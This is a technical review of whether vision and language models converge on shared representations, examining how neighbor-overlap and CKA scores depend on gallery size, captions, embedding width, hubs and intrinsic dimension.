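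Rank correlation also ignores how large the differences between scores are, which matters even among vision models. Two similarity scores can put all 3,003 pairs in the same order even if one rises steeply with competence and the other barely rises. This would reconcile the check with the paper's remark that CKA showed only a very weak trend within one modality.

### How fine is the finest level?

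Gröger and colleagues conclude from their sweep that "scaling-driven improvement in alignment is concentrated at the finest topological level". On this reading, scaling up language models mostly increases agreement about which items are closest, while agreement on broader neighborhoods has already saturated. The flattening curves support this if "saturated" means only that the score has stopped rising with model size. The score can stop rising even if the models don't agree on most of the hundred neighbors.

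"Finest" is relative to the values Gröger and colleagues tried. In a gallery of 1,024, their sweep covers the nearest 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the other items. They write on their project page that the agreement beats chance across two orders of magnitude in k, but the sweep in their paper covers one, from 10 to 100. Because the sweep includes nothing below 1%, it does not show whether the trend would strengthen further or disappear among the two or three closest items. The 0.058 at k = 1 does not help, because it is the score of a single pair.

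Other researchers dispute both words in the phrase "local convergence". You et al., who measured neighbor overlap only at k = 10, argue that the convergence is not confined to neighborhoods. Koepke et al. consider the nearest 1% of such a small sample coarse. Even using k = 1 on WIT-1024 would not settle Koepke et al.'s objection, because the nearest of 1,023 candidates may still be a poor match.

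## Changing the number of samples searched for neighbors

In the first version of their paper, from April 2026, Koepke and colleagues give an example of how poor a nearest match can be. For a picture captioned "Nokia 3110 mobile phone", the closest other caption in WIT-1024, as measured in OpenLLaMA-3B, describes a Grundig shortwave radio from about 1986. In a gallery of 10,000 items from the web, the closest caption is about another Nokia phone. If an image model also placed the radio closest, the two models would score a match on WIT-1024, but perhaps only because the gallery had no better candidate.

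An item's nearest neighbors get closer as the gallery grows. Koepke and colleagues found that in DINOv2-base, the average cosine similarity between an item and its nearest neighbor was 0.799 in WIT-1024 and 0.906 in a gallery of a million Wikipedia pictures. At k = 10, the average in the large gallery was 0.888, so an item's ten nearest neighbors there are typically closer than its single nearest neighbor in the small gallery. In OpenLLaMA-3B, the similarity to the nearest neighbor rose from 0.502 to 0.757.

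### The neighborhood fraction

The neighborhood fraction, k/n, is the number of neighbors divided by the number of samples searched. Ten neighbors are about 1% of WIT-1024 but only 0.001% of a million samples. If k stays at 10 while n grows, the fraction shrinks, and two models must agree on finer distinctions to keep the same score.

If k grows in proportion to n, the score should barely change, provided that all galleries are random samples from one large source. An item's nearest 1% then fill a region that holds about 1% of the source, whatever the sample size. The other model has its own such region, and the overlap approaches the share of one region's items that also lie in the other. A larger sample only makes the estimate less noisy. This is true of any two models, similar or not, so a stable score at k = n/100 is not by itself evidence of convergence. The evidence is how high the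 score is and how it changes as the fraction shrinks.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) varies the number of items sampled from DOCCI, a set of images with detailed captions, while keeping k close to 1% of that number. It finds relatively stable scores for k = 1 among 102 items, k = 5 among 512 and k = 10 among 1,024.

### A constructed example: agreement on categories alone

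Two hypothetical models both place every item in a gallery nearest to the other members of its category. The gallery has 64 equally large categories, such as dogs, trucks and churches. Each model orders the members of a category at random, independently of the other model.

Let m be the number of items in a category, and let k be at most m − 1. All k neighbors of a dog are then dogs in both models. As with the photo albums, the expected overlap is the chance level, with the category in place of the whole gallery:

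$$\frac{k}{m-1}$$

| Gallery size n | Category size m | k | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 1,024,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 0.0006 |
| 1,024,000 | 16,000 | 10,240 (n/100) | 0.64 |

The models are the same in every row. With 1,024 items, each dog has only 15 other dogs as possible neighbors, and two lists of ten drawn at random from those 15 overlap heavily. With 16,000 dogs, two random lists of ten almost never share an entry. Raising k to n/100 restores the score because each list then includes 64% of the dogs.

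These models agree only on the category, but a researcher who saw only the top row could easily mistake 0.67 for detailed agreement. Koepke and colleagues suspect that the scores on WIT-1024 reflect similarly coarse agreement.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and enlarged the gallery. They took up to a million items from the English part of WIT, the source of WIT-1024, and 15 million from LAION-400M, a collection of web images with accompanying text.

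They first removed duplicates, because two copies of the same picture and caption would match in any pair of models. They computed a 64-bit fingerprint from a small grayscale version of each image, and treated two images as duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most two bits. They also removed repeated captions, such as "Patent Drawing", which occurred 10,027 times in the LAION sample. This reduced the Wikipedia pool from 3.6 million items to 2.4 million and the LAION pool from 20 million to 17.3 million. They drew the galleries from the remaining items.

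The table shows the overlap between DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B, next to what the 64-category example would give at the same n and k.

| Gallery | k | Neighborhood fraction | Measured overlap | 64-category example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIT-1024 | 10 | 1 in 102 | 0.135 | 0.67 |
| WIT-1024 | 1 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.067 |
| LAION-15M | 10 | 1 in 1.5 million | 0.008 | 0.00004 |
| LAION-15M | 1 | 1 in 15 million | 0.001 | 0.000004 |

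At k = n/100 the measured overlap stayed stable across gallery sizes, where k reaches 150,000 in the largest gallery.

A larger gallery does not push the score toward zero for every pair of models. Koepke and colleagues checked this by running same-modality pairs through the larger galleries too. At k = 1, the overlap stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for DINOv2-base and DINOv2-giant. The models in each of these pairs are closely related, so high agreement is expected. DINOv2-base and CLIP, which have different training recipes, agreed less, but their score was still far more stable than the cross-modal pair's. No same-modality pair lost more than about half its score over the range of gallery sizes in which the cross-modal score at k = 1 fell about 50-fold.

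The trend with language-model quality also depended on the fraction of samples counted as neighbors. Koepke and colleagues report that, among a million items, the trend disappeared at k = 10 but returned at k = n/100, where it largely matched the original trend on WIT-1024.

The evidence that the trend returns is convincing, but the evidence that it disappears is weaker. In the first version of the paper, Koepke and colleagues say that all the models score near zero among a million items. If every score shrank by a factor of 17, a rise from 0.08 to 0.16 would become one from about 0.005 to 0.009. The better model would still share twice as many neighbors, but the trend would look flat on an axis that runs to 0.15. The paper gives no slope or correlation for the million-item gallery at k = 10, so it is unclear whether the trend vanished or only shrank with the scores.

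### How much finer than categories?

The measured overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA at k = 10 fell about 17-fold from WIT-1024 to LAION-15M. In the 64-category example, the overlap between the invented models falls about 15,600-fold. The measured overlap starts far below that of the invented models but ends nearly 200 times higher.

No other number of equal categories would fit the measurements either. About 14 categories would give the measured overlap of 0.135 on WIT-1024 at k = 10, but only about 0.00001 in a gallery of 15 million, where the measured overlap is 0.008. They would also fail to fit WIT-1024 at k = 1. If the models ordered the members of each category independently, the overlap at k = 1 would be a tenth of the overlap at k = 10, or 0.0135, but the measured overlap is 0.058, about four times as high.

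These numbers are better described as a gradual decline in agreement. Between a fraction of 1 in 102 and 1 in 1.5 million, each tenfold reduction cuts the overlap roughly in half, whereas in the category example it cuts the overlap by a factor of ten. The pair seems to share some structure at many levels, from broad topics to quite narrow ones, but less at each finer level.

Leftover duplicates are one of two things that could distort this comparison, because matches between them raise the score without showing any shared understanding. Koepke and colleagues looked at examples of nearest neighbors on which both models still agreed in the largest galleries. Most were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. In one example, a Turkish miniature of the Battle of Nicopolis matched another copy of itself.

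At k = 1, near-duplicates could account for all the remaining overlap, since 0.001 is about one query out of 1,024. It is harder to tell at k = 10, where an overlap of 0.008 amounts to about 82 shared list entries across all the queries. A famous picture with ten near-copies in the gallery could supply ten of these entries, so nine such pictures would be enough to explain the overlap. The paper doesn't count near-duplicates at k = 10, so 0.008 is an upper limit on the genuine agreement in that gallery.

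The source of the images and captions also changes. The queries come from Wikipedia, but the 15 million LAION candidates come from the general web, and a picture of a pillow for sale won't be a near neighbor of a picture of a lighthouse. The gallery may therefore be much less crowded around a typical query than its size suggests. Web captions may also be worse than Wikipedia captions, which would lower the overlap regardless of gallery size. The overlap drops even without the change of source, as the gallery grows to a million Wikipedia items. The change probably doesn't explain the gap between the measured drop and the category example's prediction either, because the example would still predict a fall of about 156-fold if only one LAION item in a hundred were a serious candidate.

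The category example therefore explains the direction of the result but not its size. Koepke and colleagues are right that a score at k = 10 on WIT-1024 cannot show fine agreement. But their numbers are also consistent with some agreement at a much finer level than broad categories. How much depends on the number of those duplicates, which has not been counted.

### Controls

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the drop depended on the choice of models or layers. They tried larger models (DINOv2-giant and OpenLLaMA-13B), two other vision models (Pixio and CLIP) and two other language models (Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B). In each case, the overlap at small fixed k fell as the gallery grew to a million samples. The pattern was the same when they chose the best layers separately for each gallery size.

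They also replaced the captions, because many Wikipedia captions are only a name and a place. A Gemini model described nearly all of the million images in detail, using an average of 478 words per image. Overlap was higher with these descriptions, but it still fell as the gallery grew.

Another possible problem is that the original score uses every item as both a query and a candidate. Enlarging the gallery then also changes which items the score averages over, and the new items might be harder. With a fixed set of queries, the score can drop only because new candidates displace old neighbors. The main experiment used the same 1,024 queries throughout, and the score still dropped.

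One can fix a radius instead of the number of neighbors. For each query in each model, Koepke and colleagues took the similarity to, say, its tenth-nearest fellow query and counted every gallery item at least that similar as a neighbor. The two models' neighborhoods can then differ in size, so they scored the overlap as intersection over union. This score stayed stable on ImageNet as they increased the number of images per class. A fixed radius takes in more items as the gallery fills up, so the fraction of the gallery in each neighborhood stays roughly constant. The result therefore confirms the one at k = n/100 but gives no new evidence about finer agreement.

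Koepke and colleagues also compared the language model Gemma-2-9B with a video model (VideoMAE-v2) and an audio model (Dasheng), using 1,000 fixed queries and galleries of up to 100,000 clips. Overlap again dropped at small fixed k and held steady at k = n/100. Even with a gallery of 1,000 clips, overlap rose only slightly with language-model quality for video and stayed flat for audio. They suggest that the audio captions may be too short to show a trend. They tested far fewer models here than for images, so these results are weaker evidence about the trend with language-model quality than about the drop in overlap.

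### Several captions for one picture

In all these experiments each image has one caption, but real data doesn't always pair images and captions one to one. In WIT, before duplicates are removed, 24.6% of the images have more than one caption and 7.1% of the captions belong to more than one image.

Koepke and colleagues tested the effect with CycleReward, a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and, in a separate part, 11 generated captions for each real image. As they gradually increased the number of images per prompt from one to 12, overlap between DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012. When they instead increased the number of captions per image, it fell from 0.110 to 0.008.

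Most of this drop probably comes from how the score works. If twelve generated images of a red bicycle share a prompt, an image model will tend to place the other eleven closest to any one of them, filling all ten places on its list. The language model has only one text for all twelve images. Because the procedure removes repeated copies of a text and excludes the query's own, the language model's ten neighbors all come from other prompts. The two lists then have no neighbors in common, even if the models agree perfectly on how the prompts relate to each other.

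Scores that use all pairs did not drop. As images per prompt increased, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. As captions per image increased, CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 and RSA between 0.37 and 0.40. The fixed-radius score was also stable after grouping all items from the same source. None of these scores is very sensitive to the exact order of close neighbors, so some of the drop could still reflect real disagreement.

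In April 2026, Koepke and colleagues left open whether the drop meant weaker alignment or a limitation of the score. In the current version they attribute the drop to a limitation of the protocol, and it should no longer count as evidence against convergence. They found a smaller version of the same effect in Wikipedia data, using captions with five images each and images with five captions each.

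The same mechanism may contribute to the drop in large galleries. One query is the rear view of a 2004 Volvo S80 in Warwick. In a gallery of a million, OpenLLaMA's nearest caption is for the *front* view of a 2004 Volvo S80 in Warwick, while DINOv2's nearest neighbor is a different picture. The two captions differ by only one word, although the pictures look very different. Removing exact duplicates does not remove pairs like this, and they become more common as the gallery grows.

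### Local or coarse

Two groups describe the agreement that everyone finds on WIT-1024 in opposite terms. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis" that networks are "converging to shared local neighborhood relationships". The name refers to Aristotle because he wrote about relations among things, whereas Plato wrote about ideal forms. Koepke and colleagues call the same agreement coarse.

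Both sides are largely right, because the nearest 1% of a gallery is local compared with CKA, which uses every pair, but coarse compared with the ten nearest items out of a million. To avoid this disagreement, Shi and colleagues suggest treating each measure as a separate criterion that two models pass or fail under a stated scale and protocol. Both sides could accept a claim such as "These models overlap by 0.135 at the nearest 1%."

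Researchers still disagree about what happens below 1%. Gröger and colleagues' hypothesis sets no lower limit on neighborhood size, but they tested none smaller than the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues tested smaller neighborhoods and found that agreement shrinks steadily and that the trend with language-model quality is no longer visible at 0.001%. On present evidence, the Aristotelian hypothesis should be limited to neighborhoods of about 1% of the samples.

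Koepke et al. go further and argue that Gröger et al.'s two main results are really one result. The two results are that, after calibration by shuffling, the trend in CKA mostly disappears and the trend in neighbor overlap survives. Koepke et al. argue that both scores pick up the same coarse overlap. This is less persuasive, because it does not explain why calibration removes one trend and not the other. You et al. note that the two kinds of score differ in what they compare (degrees of similarity, or only which items are closest) as well as in scale. Either difference could therefore explain why the two results differ, and changing the gallery size cannot show which one does.

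### What captions leave out

The most serious objection to reading the drop as disagreement between models is that the language model never got the necessary information. The caption "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog", for example, contains nothing about the overcast sky or the dune the photographer stood on. A language model given only that caption cannot pick out the pictures with the same sky and angle, however well it represents the world.

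This problem gets worse in a large gallery. We can treat a caption's embedding as the embedding of the full scene plus an error that depends on what the writer happened to mention. In a small gallery, the neighbors are far apart, so the error rarely changes their order. In a gallery of millions, the neighbors are very close together and the error is just as large, so it often changes their order. Same-modality pairs would not have this problem, because both models get the same picture or the same caption, with the same omissions. The stability of those pairs is therefore not evidence against the objection.

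Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, measured how large this error is, although for linear CKA and not for neighbor overlap. The method uses scenes with several human captions and separates what a model's embeddings of those captions have in common from what varies between them. Under the assumption that the variations are independent, the observed score is a product:

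$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}}=\mathrm{CKA}^{*}\cdot A_{\text{image}}\cdot A_{\text{text}},\qquad A(r)=\frac{\|B\|}{\|B+W/r\|}$$

Here CKA\* is the score without caption noise, B is the covariance of the common part, W is the average covariance of the varying part, and r is the number of caption embeddings averaged. A is a reliability factor between 0 and 1. If the common and varying parts have the same covariance, a single caption gives A = 0.5 and halves the observed score. Averaging five captions raises A to 0.83.

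Kutlu tested this with DINOv2-giant and 16 language models on 3,200 images and 5,000 video clips. For the clips, an estimate from two captions predicted the scores for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions to within 0.004. The correction changed the ranking of models. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher than every 7-billion-parameter language model on single captions, but after correction it scored below the Pythia language models on the video clips. Single-caption scores declined with size among the Pythia models, largely because the larger models' embeddings varied more between captions of the same scene. A trend with model size can therefore partly reflect how models respond to wording.

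Omissions clearly lower the scores, but they don't fully explain the drop in large galleries. The best evidence is that descriptions of 478 words per image did not prevent most of it. Koepke and colleagues also varied the length of the descriptions and found that cross-modal agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On WIT-1024, longer descriptions raised RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, but RSA between language models was still higher, at 0.92 to 0.99. According to Koepke and colleagues, the original captions, which Gröger and colleagues also used, are so terse that they lower agreement even between language models. Shorter captions also gave lower neighbor overlap in the DOCCI experiments.

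This weakens the objection but does not rule it out. A 500-word description may still not distinguish an image from the most similar ones among a million, and a detail in the text may have little influence on an embedding that averages over all 500 words. A more direct test would be to average the embeddings of several independent descriptions of each image in a million-item gallery and check whether the overlap at k = 10 recovers.

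How much this matters depends on the version of the hypothesis. The 2024 mathematical argument assumes that pictures and descriptions correspond one to one, so a failure caused by details missing from the descriptions would not contradict it. But many readers took the hypothesis to be about actual models and captions, and for them it makes little difference whether the models or the captions cause the lack of fine-grained agreement.

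### The 2024 authors since then

Phillip Isola, the 2024 paper's senior author, seemed relaxed about the controversy when he spoke to Quanta Magazine in January 2026, before Koepke and colleagues' paper appeared. He said half the community calls the hypothesis obvious and the other half calls it obviously wrong. Koepke and colleagues thank him in their paper for engaging openly with their disagreements.

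The closest thing to a published reply is *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, October 2026), which Isola co-wrote. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* describes the extent of convergence as unclear and cites Koepke and colleagues for the point that the agreement between images and text is mostly coarse. It then uses this coarse agreement to match image embeddings with text embeddings without any examples of which caption belongs to which picture.

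The method sorts each set of embeddings into 30 clusters and matches image clusters with text clusters by looking for the pairing with the highest CKA. It then refines the result by alternately pairing individual items and rotating one set of embeddings toward the other. Across 21 pairs of models on a standard set of captioned photographs, an average of 15.4% of the candidates were closer than the true match. Random matching would give 50%, and CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, gets 0.06%. In a gallery of 10,000, the true match would on average come after about 1,540 others, compared with 5,000 by chance, which is still far outside the ten nearest neighbors.

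Schnaus and colleagues also found that broad clusters align more consistently than local neighborhoods. When they applied the method to 14 pairs of data types, mostly scientific, neighbor overlap predicted its success less well than CKA did. One pair, which links two kinds of measurement on the same cells, had an overlap of only 0.043 but was the fifth easiest to align. They suggest that the datasets' sizes, which differ by a factor of about a hundred, distort the overlap scores. The comparison favors CKA somewhat, since the method maximizes CKA when it matches clusters.

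## What embedding dimension does to the score

An embedding's width (its number of coordinates) also affects CKA and neighbor overlap differently. This matters for the convergence claim because larger models usually have wider embeddings. In the 204 cross-modal pairs on WIT-1024, widths range from 192 to 8,192, or from 0.19 to 8 times the number of samples.

### Width and intrinsic dimension

Width only limits the number of directions in which embeddings can vary. Suppose we photograph a dog on a slowly turning platform. Each photograph's embedding may have 1,024 coordinates, but as the platform turns, the embedding moves along a curve, and a single number (the angle) is enough to locate it. These embeddings have a width of 1,024 and an intrinsic dimension of 1. Sample size sets another limit. Once their average is subtracted, 1,024 embeddings span at most 1,023 directions, even in a model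 with a width of 8,192.

One can estimate intrinsic dimension from how quickly neighbors accumulate with distance. If points lie evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the radius around one of them takes in four times as many points. In m dimensions, it takes in $2^m$ times as many. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, use an estimator based on this idea:

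$$\hat m=\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{T_K}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

Here $T_j$ is the distance from an item to its j-th nearest neighbor, and K is the number of neighbors used. If an item's three nearest neighbors are at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimated intrinsic dimension is about 1. If they are at distances 3, 3.5 and 4, it is about 4.7. (In practice, researchers use a larger K and average over many items.) In the second case, a small error in the embeddings can easily change which neighbor is closest. Intrinsic dimension is therefore more likely than width to affect neighbor overlap.

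### Why unrelated wide embeddings have a positive CKA

CKA compares two tables of inner products, one for each model, and each table includes the inner product of every item with itself. If the models are unrelated, the entries for pairs of different items match in sign about as often as they differ, so their products cancel on average. An embedding's inner product with itself is always positive, so the self-pairs raise the CKA score even when the models are unrelated.

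The wider the embeddings, the more the self-pairs dominate. Suppose each embedding has d independent coordinates with variance 1. An item's inner product with itself is then about d, while its inner product with another item is typically only about √d in size. The squares of the n self-pairs add up to about nd², and the squares of the roughly n² other pairs add up to about n²d. For two unrelated models of width d, CKA is therefore approximately

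$$\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{d+n}$$

This shortcut is not from the published papers, but it agrees with the result of Gröger and colleagues that the chance level of CKA is of order d/n when d is small compared with n. They prove that for unrelated embeddings of widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix, which CKA is built on, sum to $d_xd_y/(n-1)$ on average. With 1,024 samples, the shortcut gives unrelated models a CKA of 0.16 at a width of 192 and 0.89 at a width of 8,192.

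Neighbor overlap avoids this problem because an item is never on its own neighbor list and only the order of the distances matters. Its chance level is therefore k/(n − 1) at any width. RSA leaves out self-pairs too, and in Gröger and colleagues' simulations its chance level stayed near zero at every width.

Real embeddings inflate CKA less than the shortcut suggests, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. Replacing d with an effective number of directions, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, accounts for this, where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. If half the variance of a 4,096-wide embedding lies in one direction and the rest is spread evenly, the effective number is about 4, and the chance level of CKA falls from 0.80 to 0.004. A few coordinates with unusually large values can lower the chance level in this way.

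### How much of the CKA trend survives

The table shows how strongly each score correlates with language-model ranking before and after calibration. Gröger and colleagues tested the scores that require the most computation on a smaller set of 48 pairs, which matches each of twelve language models with each of four DINOv2 models.

| Score | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
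| Unbiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual k-NN overlap, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Linear CKA | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The Procrustes score rotates one set of embeddings to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. It should be compared with linear CKA on the same 48 pairs. (The paper lists that row as the RV coefficient, an older statistic that is identical to linear CKA on centered data.)

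The trend in CKA clearly weakens, but it may not disappear for linear CKA. With only twelve language models, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8.

Self-pairs also don't explain the whole change. Unbiased CKA leaves them out, so its chance level for a single pair of layers is already about zero, but its correlation still fell from 0.65 to −0.01. That drop must have another cause, such as the search for the best pair of layers, which the calibration also corrects.

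To isolate width, Gröger and colleagues compared vision models within each of two families, DINOv2 and AugReg. Models in a family share a design, training objective and training data, but differ in width. The comparison used only the last layers and the same 1,024 images, so neither the search over layers nor the sample size could affect it. The linear CKA threshold obtained by shuffling rose with the two models' combined width (correlation 0.88). This is good evidence that width inflates CKA in real networks, but it does not show how much of the cross-modal trend was due to width.

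### Dimension can matter without changing the chance level

The chance overlap of k/(n − 1) applies only to unrelated models. If two models share some structure, their overlap can depend on dimension, as the following calculation, which is not from the papers, shows.

Suppose that both models represent items along the same s directions, each with variance A. Each model also has d directions of private noise with variance V. All the directions are Gaussian and independent. The squared distance between two items is a sum of squared differences, one per direction. Along a shared direction, the difference between two items has variance 2A, and its square has variance 2(2A)² = 8A². Across all pairs of items, the squared distances in each model therefore have variance 8(sA² + dV²), of which the two models share 8sA². The correlation between their squared distances is

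$$\frac{sA^2}{sA^2+dV^2}$$

With s = 10, A = 1 and V = 0.1, the correlation is 0.5 for 1,000 noise directions and 0.2 for 4,000. Neighbor overlap also falls, because noise increasingly determines which items are closest, while the chance level stays the same.

The same formula gives the value that CKA would approach in an unlimited sample. In a sample of 1,024, however, the self-pairs push it the other way:

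| Noise directions | Correlation of squared distances | Raw CKA, n = 1,024 | CKA after subtracting chance and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

Raw CKA rises although the models agree less, and the correction recovers the true values.

Gröger and colleagues analyze a different case, in which the signal widens along with the noise. In their Proposition C.5, the embeddings share a fixed fraction ρ of the variance in every coordinate. The correlation of squared distances stays at ρ² at any width, because each new coordinate adds signal and noise in the same proportion. They prove that CKA in a sample of fixed size nevertheless approaches 1 as width grows. For ρ = 0.5, the correlation is always 0.25, but with 1,024 samples the approximation used above puts raw CKA at 0.63 for a width of 1,024 and 0.92 for 8,192.

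Width can also increase real agreement. A random linear map with enough outputs nearly preserves the distances between its inputs, so two such maps applied to the same pictures would give each picture similar neighbors even though neither has learned anything. However, when Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through unrelated random networks, calibrated CKA stayed at zero at every width. That result presumably depends on the inputs having many more dimensions than the outputs. Width increases agreement less in cross-modal pairs, because a picture and its caption are different inputs.

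The effect of extra width on neighbor overlap depends on what the new directions contain. If larger models mostly add noise that other models don't share, the measured trend understates how much their shared structure has grown. If larger models have less noise, overlap can rise without any new shared structure.

### Distance concentration

As the number of independent directions grows, the distances from an item to all the others become more nearly equal. Beyer and colleagues set out conditions for this effect, called distance concentration, in *When is "nearest neighbor" meaningful?* (1999). In a Gaussian cloud of 1,024 items in 10 dimensions, the nearest neighbor of a typical item is less than half as far away as the average item. In 1,000 dimensions, it is only about 6% closer than the average item. When distances are nearly equal, a small amount of noise is likely to change which items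 are closest, as *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out.

Embeddings from trained models are far less concentrated than a Gaussian cloud of the same width. With 1,024 independent coordinates, the nearest of 1,023 items would have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. In DINOv2-base, the nearest item's cosine similarity averaged 0.799 on WIT-1024. Part of this difference may come from an offset common to all the embeddings, which raises every cosine, but much of it probably reflects an intrinsic dimension well below the width.

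In their review of earlier work, Gröger and colleagues write that distance concentration inflates random neighbor overlap, citing Beyer and colleagues and a 2001 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues. If "inflate" means raising the average, their own theorem on the chance level contradicts this. Concentration makes neighbor lists less stable, which tends to lower the overlap between models that share some structure. For unrelated models, concentration can change only how much the score varies around its average.

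### Hubs

High dimension also produces hubs, items that are near neighbors of very many others. In *Nearest neighbors in high-dimensional data* (2009), Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović counted how many neighbor lists each item appears on and showed that these counts become considerably more skewed as dimension rises. They used the same counts to study hubs in *Hubs in Space* (2010). *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) reports that they attribute hubs to high intrinsic dimension.

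Hubs arise because an item slightly closer to the average of the data is also slightly closer to most other items. When all distances are nearly equal, this small difference is enough to put it on many nearest-neighbor lists. Under cosine similarity, an item whose vector points in roughly the average direction can become a hub in the same way.

Image embeddings contain hubs. *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, counted how often ImageNet pictures appeared on each other's lists of five nearest neighbors in DINOv2. The top 1% of pictures appeared on more than four times as many lists as the average picture, and 10% appeared on none. Without hubs, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% would be missing from every list. DINOv2 was the least affected by hubs of the image encoders tested.

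Hubs do not change the average chance score, but they can increase its variance. When a shuffle matches a hub in one model with a hub in the other, many lists gain a shared entry at once. If the number of lists per item has standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ in the two models, hubs add roughly $\sigma_A^2\sigma_B^2/n$ to the variance of the total number of shared entries. Without hubs, this variance is about 98 at n = 1,024 and k = 10. Each item appears on ten lists on average. A standard deviation of 10 in both models, which would roughly fit the DINOv2 figures, adds only about 10 to the variance. A standard deviation of 20 adds 156 and raises the standard deviation of the chance score from 0.0010 to 0.0016. This is still tiny compared with a score of 0.16, and calibration by shuffling accounts for the extra variance.

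Hubs that both models share are a bigger concern. Perhaps a vague caption is close to many other captions, and the plain photograph that goes with it is close to many other photographs. Suppose the models agree on which items are hubs but otherwise choose neighbors independently. If C is the covariance of the two models' list counts, the expected overlap is about

$$\frac{k+C/k}{n-1}$$

With the same hubs in both models and a standard deviation of 10, C is 100 and the overlap is 0.020, twice the chance level. With a standard deviation of 20, the overlap is 0.049. Ordinary shuffling does not remove this contribution, because it separates each hub from its counterpart in the other model. The models do agree, but on which items are generic rather than on which items are alike. Shuffling captions only among items that appear on similar numbers of lists could measure the contribution, but Gröger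 and colleagues do not report this test.

### Comparing models at equal dimension

The most direct way to control for width is to reduce all embeddings to the same number of coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by keeping the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* applied PCA to DINOv2 and several language models on WIT-1024. About 100 dimensions preserved most of the neighbor overlap, although the language models' original widths were between 1,536 and 5,120. For most models, keeping only enough directions to account for 40% of the variance left the overlap unchanged or slightly higher, as expected if the discarded directions were mostly noise that the models don't share. With very few dimensions, the overlap collapsed. On the detailed captions of DOCCI, 100 dimensions also preserved most of the overlap, but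 preserving it required a larger share of the variance.

Most of a language model's width therefore contributes little to the score, so extra dimensions alone probably don't produce the trend. But the experiment only measures how each model's overlap changes under compression, so it doesn't show whether better language models still score higher when all of them have 100 dimensions.

Two studies of astronomical data come closer to testing this. In *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026) used pictures of the same objects from two sky surveys with different resolutions and filters. They tested five families of vision models in sixteen sizes, and measured what fraction of an object's ten nearest neighbors were the same in both surveys. The average overlap was 0.022, compared with 0.003 by chance, and it rose only weakly with model size.

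They then fitted a linear map from one survey's embeddings to the other's, using about 13,000 paired objects, and measured the overlap again on 3,277 others. The average rose to 0.042. For every tenfold increase in parameters, the overlap rose by 0.0072 more with the map than without it. A wider embedding gives the map more coordinates, so they repeated the test after reducing every embedding to 256 dimensions. This difference was then 0.0086. Without the map, reducing the dimension left the average overlap almost unchanged, at about 0.024.

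These results suggest that dimension has little effect on the level of neighbor overlap, at least for galaxies. They also show that the steeper trend with a fitted map does not depend on larger models having more coordinates. They are less informative about the ordinary trend, because 0.0072 and 0.0086 are differences between two slopes and that trend was already weak.

In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) compared 36 models on images from one telescope paired with images or spectra from other instruments. Randomly projecting the embeddings to 32 or 64 dimensions preserved much of the neighbor overlap. When they replaced the embeddings with independent Gaussian numbers, the chance-corrected overlap fell to about zero, as the theorem predicts. Removing the directions of greatest variance raised neighbor overlap but lowered CKA and the Procrustes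 score, so the directions that dominate the overall geometry do not determine an item's neighbors.

Duraphe and colleagues also found that larger models did not agree more once they controlled for width, survey and model family. At the final layer, agreement was, if anything, weaker. This is the closest published test of whether the trend holds after controlling for width. However, width and parameter count usually rise together within a family, so a regression can't easily separate their effects, and controlling for width could hide a real effect of size. The test also used galaxy images, which are very different from Wikipedia images and captions, and most of these models did not train on astronomical data.

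The evidence on intrinsic dimension is more indirect. Yu and colleagues estimated it for vision models, mostly from the ConvNeXt family of convolutional networks, on photographs of natural scenes. Larger models and models trained on larger datasets had lower local intrinsic dimension. The correlation between dimension and the logarithm of parameter count was −0.76. Models with lower dimension were also more similar to one another, and this relationship was strongest when dimension was estimated from small neighborhoods.

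This could help explain a rise in neighbor overlap, since neighbors in a low-dimensional region are easier to tell apart. But Yu and colleagues measured similarity with linear regression rather than neighbor overlap. They reduced each embedding to 300 dimensions with PCA and measured how well one model's embeddings could be predicted from another's. They also didn't test language models. And because larger models had both lower dimension and better performance, we can't tell from the correlations which of these made the models more alike.

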